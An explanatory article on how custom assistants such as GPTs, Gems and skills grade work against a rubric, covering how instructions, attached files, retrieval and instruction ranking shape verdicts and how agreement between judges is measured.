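# Custom assistants that judge by a rubric: how instructions and attached files shape their verdicts, and how reliable the verdicts are

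## What is a rubric-driven custom assistant?

A rubric-driven custom assistant is a general chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that someone has set up to judge work against written criteria. The rubric consists of these criteria and a description of each score level. Teachers use these assistants to mark essays, and offices use them to screen documents or sort cases into categories. The person who sets one up, called the builder, writes instructions, attaches files and switches tools on or off, all without programming.

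### The parts of an assistant

The underlying model is the general language model that produces every answer. The instructions are text the builder writes to govern how the assistant behaves in every conversation. Knowledge files are documents the builder attaches for the assistant to consult. OpenAI suggests policies, procedures and lists of common questions. Tools are extra functions such as web search or data analysis. *GPTs in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for its custom assistants, lists these parts as instructions, knowledge and capabilities, along with example prompts for new users and two ways of connecting to outside services. Google's counterpart is the Gem, which *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* defines as a customised version of Gemini for repetitive tasks or for expertise in a new area.

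Configuring a custom assistant does not change the model's numerical weights, which are set in training, so the same model serves a teacher's grader and millions of unrelated conversations. The rubric is only text that the model reads before it answers. A general model will also mark an essay out of 20 without a rubric, using what it learned about essays and marking in training, so a plausible score is not evidence that the rubric affected it.

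Correcting the assistant in one conversation does not change how it grades in later ones. OpenAI states that its custom GPTs use neither saved memory nor earlier conversations. A teacher who persuades the grader to raise a harsh mark must still edit its instructions or files to change the standard it applies in future conversations. On consumer plans, OpenAI may train its general models on users' conversations unless they opt out, but builders cannot use that training to teach a particular grader. Builders also cannot see other people's conversations with their GPTs, so someone who shares a grader with colleagues and wants to check it must ask them for its verdicts.

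OpenAI separates GPTs, which people build and use inside ChatGPT, from assistants that developers build by calling a model from their own software. The difference matters because in much of the research on model judges (language models that score or classify work), researchers called a model directly and sent it the exact rubric and essay they chose. With a packaged assistant such as a GPT, how much of an attached file reaches the model depends on the product.

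### From custom GPTs and Gems to skills

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in late 2023. Its *Introducing GPTs* describes building one as no harder than starting a conversation. The builder supplies instructions and extra knowledge, then picks what the GPT can do. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 3 million GPTs by January 2024 and an outside estimate of about 159,000 active ones in the public store a few weeks later. Most of the rest were presumably private or abandoned. Google followed in 2024 with Gems, which it billed as "custom versions of Gemini" (Li, *Gemini app replacing Gems with skills in November*, 2026).

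Both companies are now replacing these products with skills. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills* explains that a skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with reference files, that the assistant opens only when it is relevant to a request. Google describes its skills as reusable instructions for Gemini to apply a team's rules, templates and reference files. OpenAI bundles skills with connected apps and reference files into plugins. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude also accept skill files, and Comms With AI found no plan to retire anything on either.

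The timetable, as it stood in early December 2026:

| Product | Accounts | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom GPTs | All plans, unless deferred | 11 December 2026 | GPTs stop running |
| Custom GPTs | FedRAMP workspaces, and Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral | 28 February 2027 | GPTs stop running |
| Gems | Personal | 17 November 2026 | Gems become read-only |
| Gems | Personal | 17 December 2026 | Google removes Gems |
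| Gems | Business and enterprise | No sooner than 1 March 2027 | Skills replace Gems |
| Gems | Education | No sooner than 1 June 2027 | Skills replace Gems |

FedRAMP is the US government's security programme for cloud services. The dates for personal Gems come from *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* (Siddiqui, 2026). The other dates come from Comms With AI, which checked the companies' own pages on 4 December.

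Several dates have already moved. At the start of November, OpenAI still gave 11 February 2027 as the deferred date for custom GPTs, but it has since pushed that date back by seventeen days. Google planned to start bringing skills to Workspace, its suite for organisations, on 5 October, as McNeal reported in *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (2026). Google had paused the rollout by the middle of that month, according to Mehta's *Gemini Skills rollout has hit a speed bump for some users* (2026), but later resumed it. The two dates for Workspace Gems are only the earliest possible ones. OpenAI tells customers to go by the notice in their own account, and anyone who uses a grader regularly should do the same.

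A grader made of a rubric and a few documents loses little when it moves to a plugin. According to Januschewsky, OpenAI's migration tool turns the instructions into a skill and copies the knowledge files into the plugin's reference files. The tool does not carry over unpublished edits, sharing settings, custom connections to outside services or the builder's choice of model. Losing the choice of model can affect scores, because a different model may apply the same rubric differently. People who rely on a grader that somebody else built could also lose access to it. OpenAI warns in its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it.

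Google converts a Gem's instructions and supported files into a draft skill. Siddiqui notes that skills limit attachments to 100 megabytes in total and don't accept some formats that Gems did, including the old Word format, .doc. A teacher whose marked sample essays are .doc files could lose the examples that show the grader what a pass looks like. Unlike with Gems, files attached from Google Drive update in real time, so a colleague who edits the course handbook changes the material the grader uses, perhaps halfway through a batch of marking. And a user can run several skills in one chat, whereas each Gem had its own separate conversations.

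Most findings from studies of custom GPTs and Gems will stay relevant after those products are discontinued, because the successor also works by giving an unchanged model the builder's text. The main difference is how and when that text loads.

### An example grader and its rubric

In an invented example, a teacher of a first-year history course builds an essay grader. In the instructions, the teacher tells the assistant to score each essay on four criteria (argument, evidence, organisation and language), giving each a whole number from 0 to 5 and a short reason, then add up the scores and report a pass at 12 out of 20 or above. The teacher attaches five knowledge files: the rubric, the course handbook, and three sample essays that the teacher has marked at 8, 12 and 17. The teacher also switches web search off.

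The rubric describes each level in a sentence. Under evidence, for example, an essay scores 0 if it cites nothing, 3 if specific sources support most of its claims, and 4 if they support every main claim.

This is an analytic rubric, in which the judge scores each criterion separately and a rule combines the scores. With a holistic rubric, the judge reads the whole essay and gives one overall score, guided by a description of a typical essay at each level. The two methods can give different verdicts on the same essay. An essay with 5 for argument, 5 for evidence, 2 for organisation and 0 for language totals 12 and passes the example course, although a teacher marking holistically might well fail it for being so badly written. An essay with four 3s also totals 12, but the criterion scores show that the two essays are very different, which holistic scores would not.

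Analytic scores are useful for checking an assistant because they show where a judge's scores differ from the teacher's. This works only if the judge assesses each criterion separately. If a good first impression raises all four scores together, known as the halo effect, they provide little more information than a single score.

Rubrics also differ in whether they use graded scales or yes/no criteria. On a graded scale, the judge rates how well the essay meets a criterion. With a yes/no criterion, the judge decides only whether the essay meets it, such as whether the opening paragraph states a thesis or every quotation has a source. The teacher could replace the four scales with twenty yes/no questions worth a point each and keep both the 20-point total and the pass mark. Graded scales preserve degree, but two careful readers can disagree about which level applies, such as whether an essay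 supports "most" of its claims or "every main" one. With yes/no criteria, the builder does the weighing instead of the judge, by breaking quality down into questions that have a definite answer. This is easy for citation practice but much harder for the force of an argument, and a builder who tries may end up rewarding essays that meet the criteria without arguing well.

Either kind of answer can go with either kind of rubric. For example, a single pass or fail verdict on a whole essay is a yes/no answer under a holistic rubric.

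### Measuring agreement between judges

We can test whether the grader can stand in for the teacher by comparing their scores, but the result depends heavily on how we measure agreement. Suppose the teacher marks five essays and then runs them through two versions of the grader, one severe and one erratic. The numbers are invented.

| Essay | Teacher | Severe grader | Erratic grader |
|---|---|---|---|
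| A | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| D | 16 | 11 | 19 |
| E | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| Average | 14 | 9 | 14 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, where one falls as the other rises, to 1, where the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The severe grader marks every essay five points lower than the teacher does, so it ranks the essays in the same order and its correlation with the teacher is 1. Yet the teacher passes four of the five students and the severe grader passes one. Correlation does not reflect this difference, because adding or subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

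Correlation doesn't detect severity, which is a judge's tendency to score lower than a reference. The simplest estimate of severity is the average difference between their scores, which is five points for the severe grader here. A judge that scores higher than the reference is lenient. Both terms are relative, so if the rest of the department would have given these essays an average of 9, the teacher is lenient compared with them. The erratic grader misses the teacher's score by three points on four essays out of five, but its errors cancel out. Its average therefore equals the teacher's and its severity is zero, although its correlation with the teacher is only 0.69. Adding five points to every score would fully correct the severe grader, but no constant correction would help the erratic one.

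Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories, such as pass and fail. It starts from the share of cases on which two judges agree and discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The teacher and the severe grader agree on essays A and E, which is 40 per cent of the essays. The teacher passes 80 per cent of essays and the severe grader 20 per cent. Two judges who passed essays at random at those rates would both pass an essay 16 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2) and both fail it another 16 per cent (0.2 × 0.8), so they would agree by chance 32 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.40 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.12, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

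The erratic grader agrees with the teacher on three of the five essays, but its kappa is −0.25. Both judges pass four of the five, and random verdicts at those rates would agree 68 per cent of the time, more than the 60 per cent observed. High raw agreement can therefore mean very little when nearly every essay passes.

Plain kappa is poorly suited to scores on a scale because it treats a one-point disagreement the same as a ten-point one. Researchers who study essay scoring often use quadratic weighted kappa instead, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. For the totals in the table, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.48 for the severe grader and 0.69 for the erratic one.

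The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures what share of all the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the essays. In the form that demands absolute agreement, the rest of the variation comes from differences between the judges' averages and from leftover inconsistency:

ICC = essay variance / (essay variance + judge variance + leftover variance)

For the teacher and the severe grader, the variance between essays is 14.5, and the variance between the two judges' averages, 14 and 9, is 12.5. There is no residual variance, because the gap between the judges is the same on every essay. The ICC is 14.5 divided by the total variance of 27, or 0.54. Another form of the ICC measures only consistency, so it leaves out the judge variance, and on the same scores it is exactly 1. If a study reports an ICC without naming the form, readers can't tell whether a five-point gap between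 judges would have lowered it.

The ICC also depends on how much the essays vary in quality. If the teacher's marks had been 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, and the severe grader had still marked each essay five points lower, the variance between essays would have shrunk to 2.5 and the ICC to 0.17, although the grader's behaviour would not have changed. The same judge gets a higher ICC in a class of mixed ability than in a class of similar students, so an ICC of 0.8 in one study and 0.6 in another may reflect differences between the students more than differences between the assistants.

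## What does the model read before it gives a verdict?

A model bases its verdict on its training and on one stretch of text, called the context. It has no other access to the rubric, the course or the teacher's wishes. The assistant's software assembles this text for every reply, mostly hidden from the person asking for a mark. Depending on the product and the files, the context may contain the whole rubric, a few passages of it or none.

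### One request, step by step

A teacher starts a conversation with the example history grader, pastes in an essay on the causes of the English Civil War and types "Please mark this". The software starts the context with the company's system text, which sets general rules of conduct and describes the tools the model can call. It then adds the teacher's instructions, which apply to every conversation with the GPT, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. Text from the knowledge files follows, and the teacher's message, including the essay, comes last.

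Before it gives scores, the model may request a tool, such as a file search or a calculation. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and passes it all back to the model, which either calls another tool or writes the scores and reasons. If the teacher then pastes in a second essay, the context also holds the first essay, its marks and anything the teacher said about them, all of which may affect the next mark.

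The order of the pieces varies between products, but the ingredients are much the same:

| Text | Who writes it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| System text | The company | Every reply |
| Builder's instructions | The teacher | Every reply, in a custom GPT |
| File text | The teacher, and the students who wrote the sample essays | Every reply if the software places files whole; otherwise when a search finds a passage |
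| Tool results | A program or a website | After the model calls a tool |
| Earlier messages | The user and the model | From the second message onwards |
| Submitted essay | The student | Once the user sends it |

Software usually labels each piece of text with a role, so that the model can tell the teacher's "score from 0 to 5" from the same words in an essay. The format for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The labels are part of the text the model reads, and it learned in training how to respond to them. The model may still treat text in a submitted essay as an instruction.

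### The ranking of instructions

The pieces of a context can contradict one another. For instance, the teacher may tell the grader to use whole numbers, while a colleague who uses it asks for half marks. Companies train their models to settle such conflicts through what researchers call the instruction hierarchy. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) defines this as a rule that a model follows a lower-priority instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher-priority one.

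OpenAI (2025) calls its version the chain of command and describes it in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The company's hard rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. A person who builds a GPT presumably counts as a developer. When instructions conflict, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should put the "letter and spirit" of the higher one first. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, adds that the model ignores untrusted data by default, so it should not follow a command inside a quoted document. It also says that when two instructions have the same rank, an explicit one overrides an implicit one, and after that a later one overrides an earlier one. So if the teacher's instructions give the pass mark as 12 near the top and as 10 further down, the model should use 10.

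The ranking applies only where instructions conflict. "Give half marks" contradicts "give whole numbers". But if the rubric doesn't mention leniency, "be generous, she has been ill" doesn't contradict it, and a model that follows every instruction could act on that request. A teacher who wants the same standard for every user has to write that into the instructions.

Models learn the ranking from examples. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), researchers took pairs of system and user prompts and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompts. They then trained models by reinforcement learning. When the prompts conflicted, they rewarded answers that followed the system prompt, dropped the conflicting part of the user's request and still helped with the rest. By this standard, if a grader has been told to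 score in whole numbers and a colleague asks for half marks and reasons in Spanish, it should give whole numbers with reasons in Spanish.

A model can mishandle a type of conflict between instructions that its training examples left out. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* examined two training sets, OpenAI's IH-Challenge and NVIDIA's HieraSuite, and found that both lacked conflicts in which each instruction tells the model to process the other as text. The researchers built 9,544 such cases. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. A model that ranks the system message above the user's adds the tags. After fine-tuning two models on these cases, the researchers concluded that the missing type complements the existing ones. A grader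 could face a similar conflict by accident if its instructions are to score whatever the user sends and a colleague sends "Put the text above into plainer English".

Finished models differ in how far they follow the ranking. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes several tests. One, Control Illusion, combines 100 tasks with six pairs of conflicting constraints and runs each pair in both directions, which makes 1,200 prompts. Without the reversal, a model that tends to give short answers anyway would seem to follow the ranking whenever the system message asked for one. Another test, Choose Sides, gave eight models 41 pairs of constraints. Some models followed the ranking, some showed no effect of rank, and some favoured the lower-ranked instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) distinguish failures to identify the instructions that apply, failures to resolve the conflict correctly, and failures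 to carry out a correct resolution.

Researchers in these tests called models directly and mostly used artificial rules that a program can check, so the results don't give a failure rate for a packaged essay grader. They do show that the ranking is a learned tendency, so builders should test it rather than assume it holds, especially on an unfamiliar model.

Models can also get this ranking wrong when they judge other models' work. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) gave model judges pairs of responses to compare. When the system and user prompts conflicted, the judges tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On examples from IHEval, an earlier test with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. The judges were assessing whether another model had obeyed a system prompt, which is a different task from obeying one. Still, the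 result matters to anyone who plans to have one model check whether another followed the builder's instructions.

### Files placed whole

Software can put the full text of an attached file into the model's context, or it can use retrieval, which means searching the file and adding only the passages that match best. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a combination of the two. The models it covers can read at most 128,000 tokens at once, or roughly 200 pages (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly in the context and also sends all of it to a search index. If the files total less than 110,000 tokens, the model reads everything.

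When several files together exceed the limit, the software first divides 55,000 tokens equally among them. It then divides another 55,000 among the files that didn't fit, in proportion to how much text each has left. Suppose the teacher's rubric is 2,000 tokens long, the three sample essays are 3,000 each and the course handbook is 160,000, or about 250 pages. An equal share is 11,000 tokens, so the rubric and the essays fit whole. The handbook gets 11,000 tokens in the first step and 55,000 in the second, which leaves 94,000 that the model can reach only through search.

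If the teacher had instead put the rubric in an appendix at the end of the handbook, it would probably be in the part that only a search can reach. With a single long document, the software takes text from the beginning until it reaches the limit, and it presumably does the same with each of several documents. A short rubric is therefore safer in its own file.

These figures are only a guide to the mechanism. OpenAI warns that they may change without notice and that the amount of text placed directly depends on how the customer uses the file. It gives no separate allowance for a GPT's knowledge files. A GPT accepts up to 20 files of up to 512 megabytes each, which can hold far more text than the model could read at once, so a successful upload is not evidence that the model will read the whole file.

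A file's format also affects what the model reads. ChatGPT Enterprise runs code to read spreadsheets, even those that contain mostly prose. It extracts only the text from PDFs attached as knowledge, and it does not process pictures inside Word files. The model therefore reads a rubric in an Excel grid through code, and a rubric scanned as an image might not reach the model. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* recommends clean, text-based files and warns builders against relying on images alone.

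### Files searched by retrieval

Retrieval starts before anyone submits an essay. The software splits each file into passages and turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a request comes in, the model writes a search phrase, and the software converts the phrase into a vector too. It then compares the phrase with each passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

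cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) / (length of one vector × length of the other)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, which suggests unrelated content.

Suppose a student has written a commentary on a single historical document. Under the rubric's evidence criterion, an essay that relies on one source scores 2. The rubric makes an exception for the document commentary, where students use only the set text and lose no marks for it. The model searches for "score levels for evidence and support of claims", and the software keeps the two best passages. The search phrase has the vector (2, 1, 0), which is made up for this example. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

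| Passage of the rubric | Vector | Similarity | Added to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels for evidence | (3, 1, 0) | 0.99 | Yes |
| Levels for argument | (1, 2, 0) | 0.80 | Yes |
| Levels for organisation and language | (1, 3, 0) | 0.71 | No |
| Exception for the document commentary | (1, 0, 2) | 0.40 | No |
| Pass mark | (0, 1, 2) | 0.20 | No |

For the first passage, the sum is 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 7. The lengths are √5 and √10, and their product is 7.07. Dividing 7 by 7.07 gives 0.99. For the exception, the sum is 2 and the product of the lengths is 5, and 2 divided by 5 is 0.40.

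The exception decides this student's result, but it isn't in the text the model retrieves. Suppose the essay deserves 3 on each of the other three criteria and, with the exception, 4 for evidence. It should pass with 13. The model follows the retrieved passage and gives it 2 for evidence, so it fails with 11. The teacher would struggle to spot the mistake, because the reason given for the 2 would quote the rubric accurately. The missing pass mark does no harm, since the teacher also put it in the instructions. But the level descriptions for organisation and language are missing too, so the model has to score those criteria from their names and its general training.

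Better searching reduces the risk. OpenAI's software matches keywords as well as comparing meanings, so it could find the exception if the search phrase included the word "commentary". More searches also help. According to OpenAI's guide, which describes an older generation of models, GPT-series models search once per request, while o-series models typically search two or three times and can build on earlier results. But a search for exceptions needs a phrase about exceptions, and nothing in the evidence levels would prompt the model to write one.

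Retrieval suits questions whose answer is in one place, such as OpenAI's example of a question about a company's early retirement policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach can perform poorly at summarising very large documents or comparing several. Grading resembles these harder tasks because every criterion and exception may apply to every essay, so retrieval is a poor way to supply a rubric even when the search works as designed.

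A builder can reveal some of the gaps. OpenAI offers sample instructions that require the assistant to give the section number, section title and exact text behind each answer, and to reply "No information found" when the document has none. The teacher could require the same for each of the four scores and compare the quotations with the rubric. In the invented case, this check would reveal the missing levels for organisation and language, but not the missing exception, because the quotation for the evidence score would be genuine. Even a passage that reaches the context may not change the score.

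### Skills and the rubric that never loads

In a custom GPT, at least the builder's instructions are always in the context. Skills, which are replacing GPTs and Gems, load in stages. The website for Agent Skills, the open format for skills, calls these discovery, activation and execution. The sizes below come from Anthropic, which developed the format.

| Stage | What the model reads | In the example grader | Size |
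|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The name and description of every available skill | "Scores first-year history essays against the course rubric" | About 100 tokens per skill |
| Activation | The skill's full instructions | The four criteria, the scale and the pass mark | Under 5,000 tokens |
| Execution | Linked files, as needed | The handbook and the sample essays | No practical limit |

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how a model loads a skill for PDF files. At the start, the context holds the system prompt, the names and descriptions of all installed skills, and the user's message. If the model judges the PDF skill relevant, it uses a tool to read the skill's main instruction file. That file mentions a second one about filling in forms, which the model opens only if the task involves a form. Loading the files in stages lets a user install many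 skills without filling the context with text that most requests don't need.

Loading instructions only when a request matches their description can also leave a grader without its rubric. "Mark this essay with the course rubric" is an obvious match, but a teacher who pastes in the essay and asks "Is this good enough to pass?" may get an answer from the general model with no rubric in the context. That answer could still include a fluent justification and a mark out of 20. The model may also load the instructions without opening the linked file that defines the score levels.

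Anthropic tells builders to take particular care with a skill's name and description, because the model uses them to decide whether to load it. It gives no figure for how often the model fails to load a relevant skill. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant, but that users can also select one with an @ mention. Siddiqui reports the same two routes for shared Gemini skills. When marking a batch of essays, it is safer to name the grader each time than to rely on the model to load it.

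Workspace administrators can roughly check whether the rubric was used. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, they can see how many times people invoked each skill in the past 30 days. If a department marked 200 essays in that time, each in a separate chat, and the count is 140, some of the marking probably happened without the rubric. The comparison is unreliable if teachers mark several essays in one chat.

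The move from GPTs to plugins can add steps before the model reads a rubric, because knowledge files become reference files. If plugins load in the stages described above, the model reads a rubric that the teacher kept in a knowledge file only in the third stage, after loading the skill and opening the right file. Teachers can avoid this by copying the criteria and score levels into the skill's main instructions.

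It is less clear how a skill's text ranks against other instructions. In Anthropic's example, the model reads the skill with a tool, so the rubric arrives as a tool result. When instructions conflict, gpt-oss ranks tool results last, below the user's messages. A company can train its models to give skills more weight than other tool results, but a builder can't assume that a rubric in a skill has the same authority as one in a GPT's instructions.

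### Code, web search and connected apps

Code is the most useful tool for a grader that has to add up scores. A language model can get the sum wrong when it writes out a total, but a program returns the same total every time it is given the same four scores. Anthropic gives this as a general reason for including code in skills, describing it as "consistent and repeatable". When the model runs such a program, only the output enters the context. In the invented commentary case, the program would receive 3, 2, 3 and 3, return 11 and report a fail. That verdict would be wrong despite the correct sum, because the 2 should have been a 4 and the program has no way to check the scores it receives.

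Web search can help a grader check that a cited book exists, but it can also bring another institution's marking guide into the context alongside the teacher's rubric. An essay with 9 out of 20 fails the example course but would pass at a university with a pass mark of 40 per cent. The teacher's explicit pass mark should take precedence in that case. An outside standard is more likely to affect the verdict where the rubric is vague, for example if the model finds another university's definition of a "specific source". This risk is a good reason for the example teacher to keep web search off.

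What the model reads depends partly on the tools it can use. A GPT with apps enabled can use the tools available to the person using it, so two colleagues could submit the same essay to the same grader and the model could read different supporting material for each. Siddiqui notes that Deep Research, Google's tool for extended web research, does not yet work inside Gemini skills, so a Gem that used it to look into a student's sources would lose that step when moved to a skill.

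### Where to put the rubric

In both *Creating and editing GPTs* and *Troubleshooting GPTs*, OpenAI advises putting rules, tone and workflow in the instructions and keeping knowledge files for reference material, such as handbooks and guides. By this advice, the example teacher should have put the rubric in the instructions instead of attaching it as a file, because the criteria, score levels, exceptions and pass mark are all rules. The handbook is reference material and can stay attached.

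OpenAI offers no measurements to support the advice, but the way GPTs work gives two good reasons to follow it. First, the instructions are in the context for every reply, while text from a file may be there only if a search retrieves it. Second, models are trained to treat the builder's instructions as commands, but may read a rule in a file as information about how somebody marks essays. In a skill, the closest equivalent to a GPT's instructions is the main instruction file, which the model reads in full, but only when it loads the skill.

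It is harder to decide where the sample essays belong, because they are reference material but also show what the score levels mean. OpenAI recommends that a GPT that has to apply specific definitions or classifications have brief examples of acceptable and unacceptable output in its instructions. Three whole essays are too long for that, so the teacher could put a short extract for each level in the instructions, with the mark and the reason for it, and leave the full essays in the files.

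OpenAI also advises builders to separate sections clearly, set out multi-step processes explicitly ("When X happens, do Y") and favor saying what to do over long lists of prohibitions. If a GPT does not follow its instructions, OpenAI recommends shortening them, removing duplicate or conflicting rules and adding one or two examples. Duplicates are the most likely problem for a grader. If a teacher copies the rubric into the instructions, leaves the original file attached and later changes only one of them, the GPT has two different standards.

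### What carries over between sessions

Each new session with a custom GPT starts with the same instructions, files and choice of tools, but nothing from earlier sessions. According to OpenAI, GPTs also don't use the user's custom instructions, which are the preferences they can set for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. If a teacher has told ChatGPT to be brief and blunt, that preference will not carry over to the grader.

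A user can bypass this separation by accident. On the web version of ChatGPT, typing @ brings a GPT into an ongoing conversation, which keeps its existing context. If the teacher has just complained for ten messages about a student's attendance, the grader reads those complaints before it reads the essay. The teacher can avoid this by starting a new session with the grader.

Skills run inside ordinary chats and share the context with everything else there. That could include a second skill with a different marking scheme, or the user's personal preferences, which a custom GPT would leave out. Two colleagues using the same grading skill may therefore start from different contexts, even in new chats.

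The underlying model can also change between sessions while the builder's text stays the same. A GPT's builder can recommend a model, but users can switch to another if their account offers a choice. When OpenAI retires a model, it moves the GPTs that relied on it to a similar current one. The teacher's grader would then send the same rubric to a model the teacher has never tested.

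## Do attached files change the verdict as the builder intended?

Giving a model a written policy usually improves its verdicts, but most of them stay the same. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a grader with an attached rulebook. It compared hand-assigned labels for 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky with the labels given by models called directly. The policy text ranged from 242 words of category definitions to 3,014 words with reasons, detailed rules and exceptions. On 1,000 random posts, the detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a judge catches most violations and raises few false alarms. It rose largely because models with the detailed rules flagged roughly half as many posts. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's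 own moderation system.

Yet a model gave the same verdict on 95 to 96 per cent of posts whichever version of the policy it read. Presumably the category names alone are enough to classify most posts, so the rules matter only in borderline cases. The same is probably true of essays, where a rubric helps most near the boundary between two levels.

This study gave the models the whole policy, which was short. With longer attached files, the software may not retrieve the relevant rule, or the model may miss it, contradict it or give weight to something irrelevant.

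### When the search misses the rule

*CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken claims, including claims about traffic law. It searches the law and labels each claim supported, contradicted or not covered. It was right on 80.1 per cent of 141 test claims. Of its 28 errors, 23 were "not covered" answers to claims that the law settles, and 13 of those followed a failed search. Even so, the system made only 5 serious errors when it searched the law, compared with 20 when it relied on the model's own knowledge.

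This system could answer "not covered", so when a search failed, it often gave that answer instead of a wrong ruling. A grader that must score every criterion from 0 to 5 will give a number even if the search fails. Adding the "No information found" reply from OpenAI's sample instructions would give it a similar option.

Exceptions are especially easy to lose. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested models on questions about credit-card agreements, giving them either the whole agreement or eight passages retrieved by a search that split the text into 900-token pieces. Accuracy was slightly lower with the passages. The researchers inspected the errors and found that the passages often left out conditions, exceptions or links between sections. The missing exception for document commentaries in the invented history rubric is the same kind of error.

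Even a fairly good search misses the right rule in some cases. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort sentences from party manifestos into 49 categories. The models usually read only the 30 entries in the codebook (the list of categories and their definitions) that were most similar to the sentence. The correct entry was among them about 93 per cent of the time, so the models had to classify the other 7 per cent of sentences without the definition they needed.

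Builders sometimes report what looks like a retrieval failure. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT Knowledge Versus External Actions*, a builder describes a GPT with two Word files, one of about 40 kilobytes and one of about 300. The GPT answered accurately from the small file, but usually found only what was near the beginning of the large one, unless the words "Searching Knowledge" appeared on screen. The software may have placed the start of the large file in the context and left the rest to a search that didn't always run, but this is a guess, because the builder couldn't see the context.

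### When the model overlooks text it has

A model can repeat the right text accurately without using it properly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Even when they reproduced all the relevant evidence from a long input, they sometimes failed problems they could solve when the input was short.

Larger models have trouble with long contexts too. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four flagship models on three sets of search tasks. Long before the context was full, the models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers, even on easy or moderately difficult questions. These tasks fill the context with search results, so they are more like grading with many attached documents than grading with a two-page rubric.

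Models can make errors even when they have exactly the right document. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) gave models medical questions together with the case report that contained the answer, and they still made many mistakes. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, more than 40 per cent of the errors came from doing a different task from the one asked, for example by adding treatments that the report did not recommend. A grader would make a similar mistake if it read the history rubric and then rewarded whatever usually makes an essay good.

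It is harder to tell whether a model has overlooked a particular rule in a policy. Majumdar's team asked two models to cite the policy when justifying their verdicts on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3 per cent of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5 per cent. Some of these rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a model can also use a rule without citing it. No published study appears to measure how often a grader misses a rubric criterion as its attached files get longer.

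### When the file contradicts what the model believes

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this failure directly in *Judging Against the Reference*. They asked 13 model judges whether an answer matched a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. If the reference names the wrong goalkeeper, a judge that follows it should accept that name and reject the right one. The table shows the judges' accuracy on science questions, the hardest of the four question sets, with references swapped at random.

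| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50 per cent. Most of the lost accuracy came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's existing belief, which suggests that the judges could compare an answer with the reference but relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the file.

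Firmer instructions only partly helped. For GPT-4o on the same questions, explicitly telling the model to follow the reference cut the loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. The small loss for GPT-5 suggests that newer reasoning models have largely overcome this problem when they compare short answers. Applying a definition to a whole text is harder, and most of the evidence on that comes from older models.

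Mishra and colleagues tested whether models follow a codebook's definitions by moving each definition to a different label, so that the entry under "rally" might describe a march. A model that followed the codebook would use the new labels. Mistral 7B did so for 11 per cent of news reports about protests, 13 per cent of reports about political violence and 3 per cent of manifesto sentences. It kept the original label more often, in 56, 21 and 30 per cent of cases respectively. In a smaller test, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definitions 24.5 per cent of the time for the protest and political violence reports, and never for the manifesto sentences.

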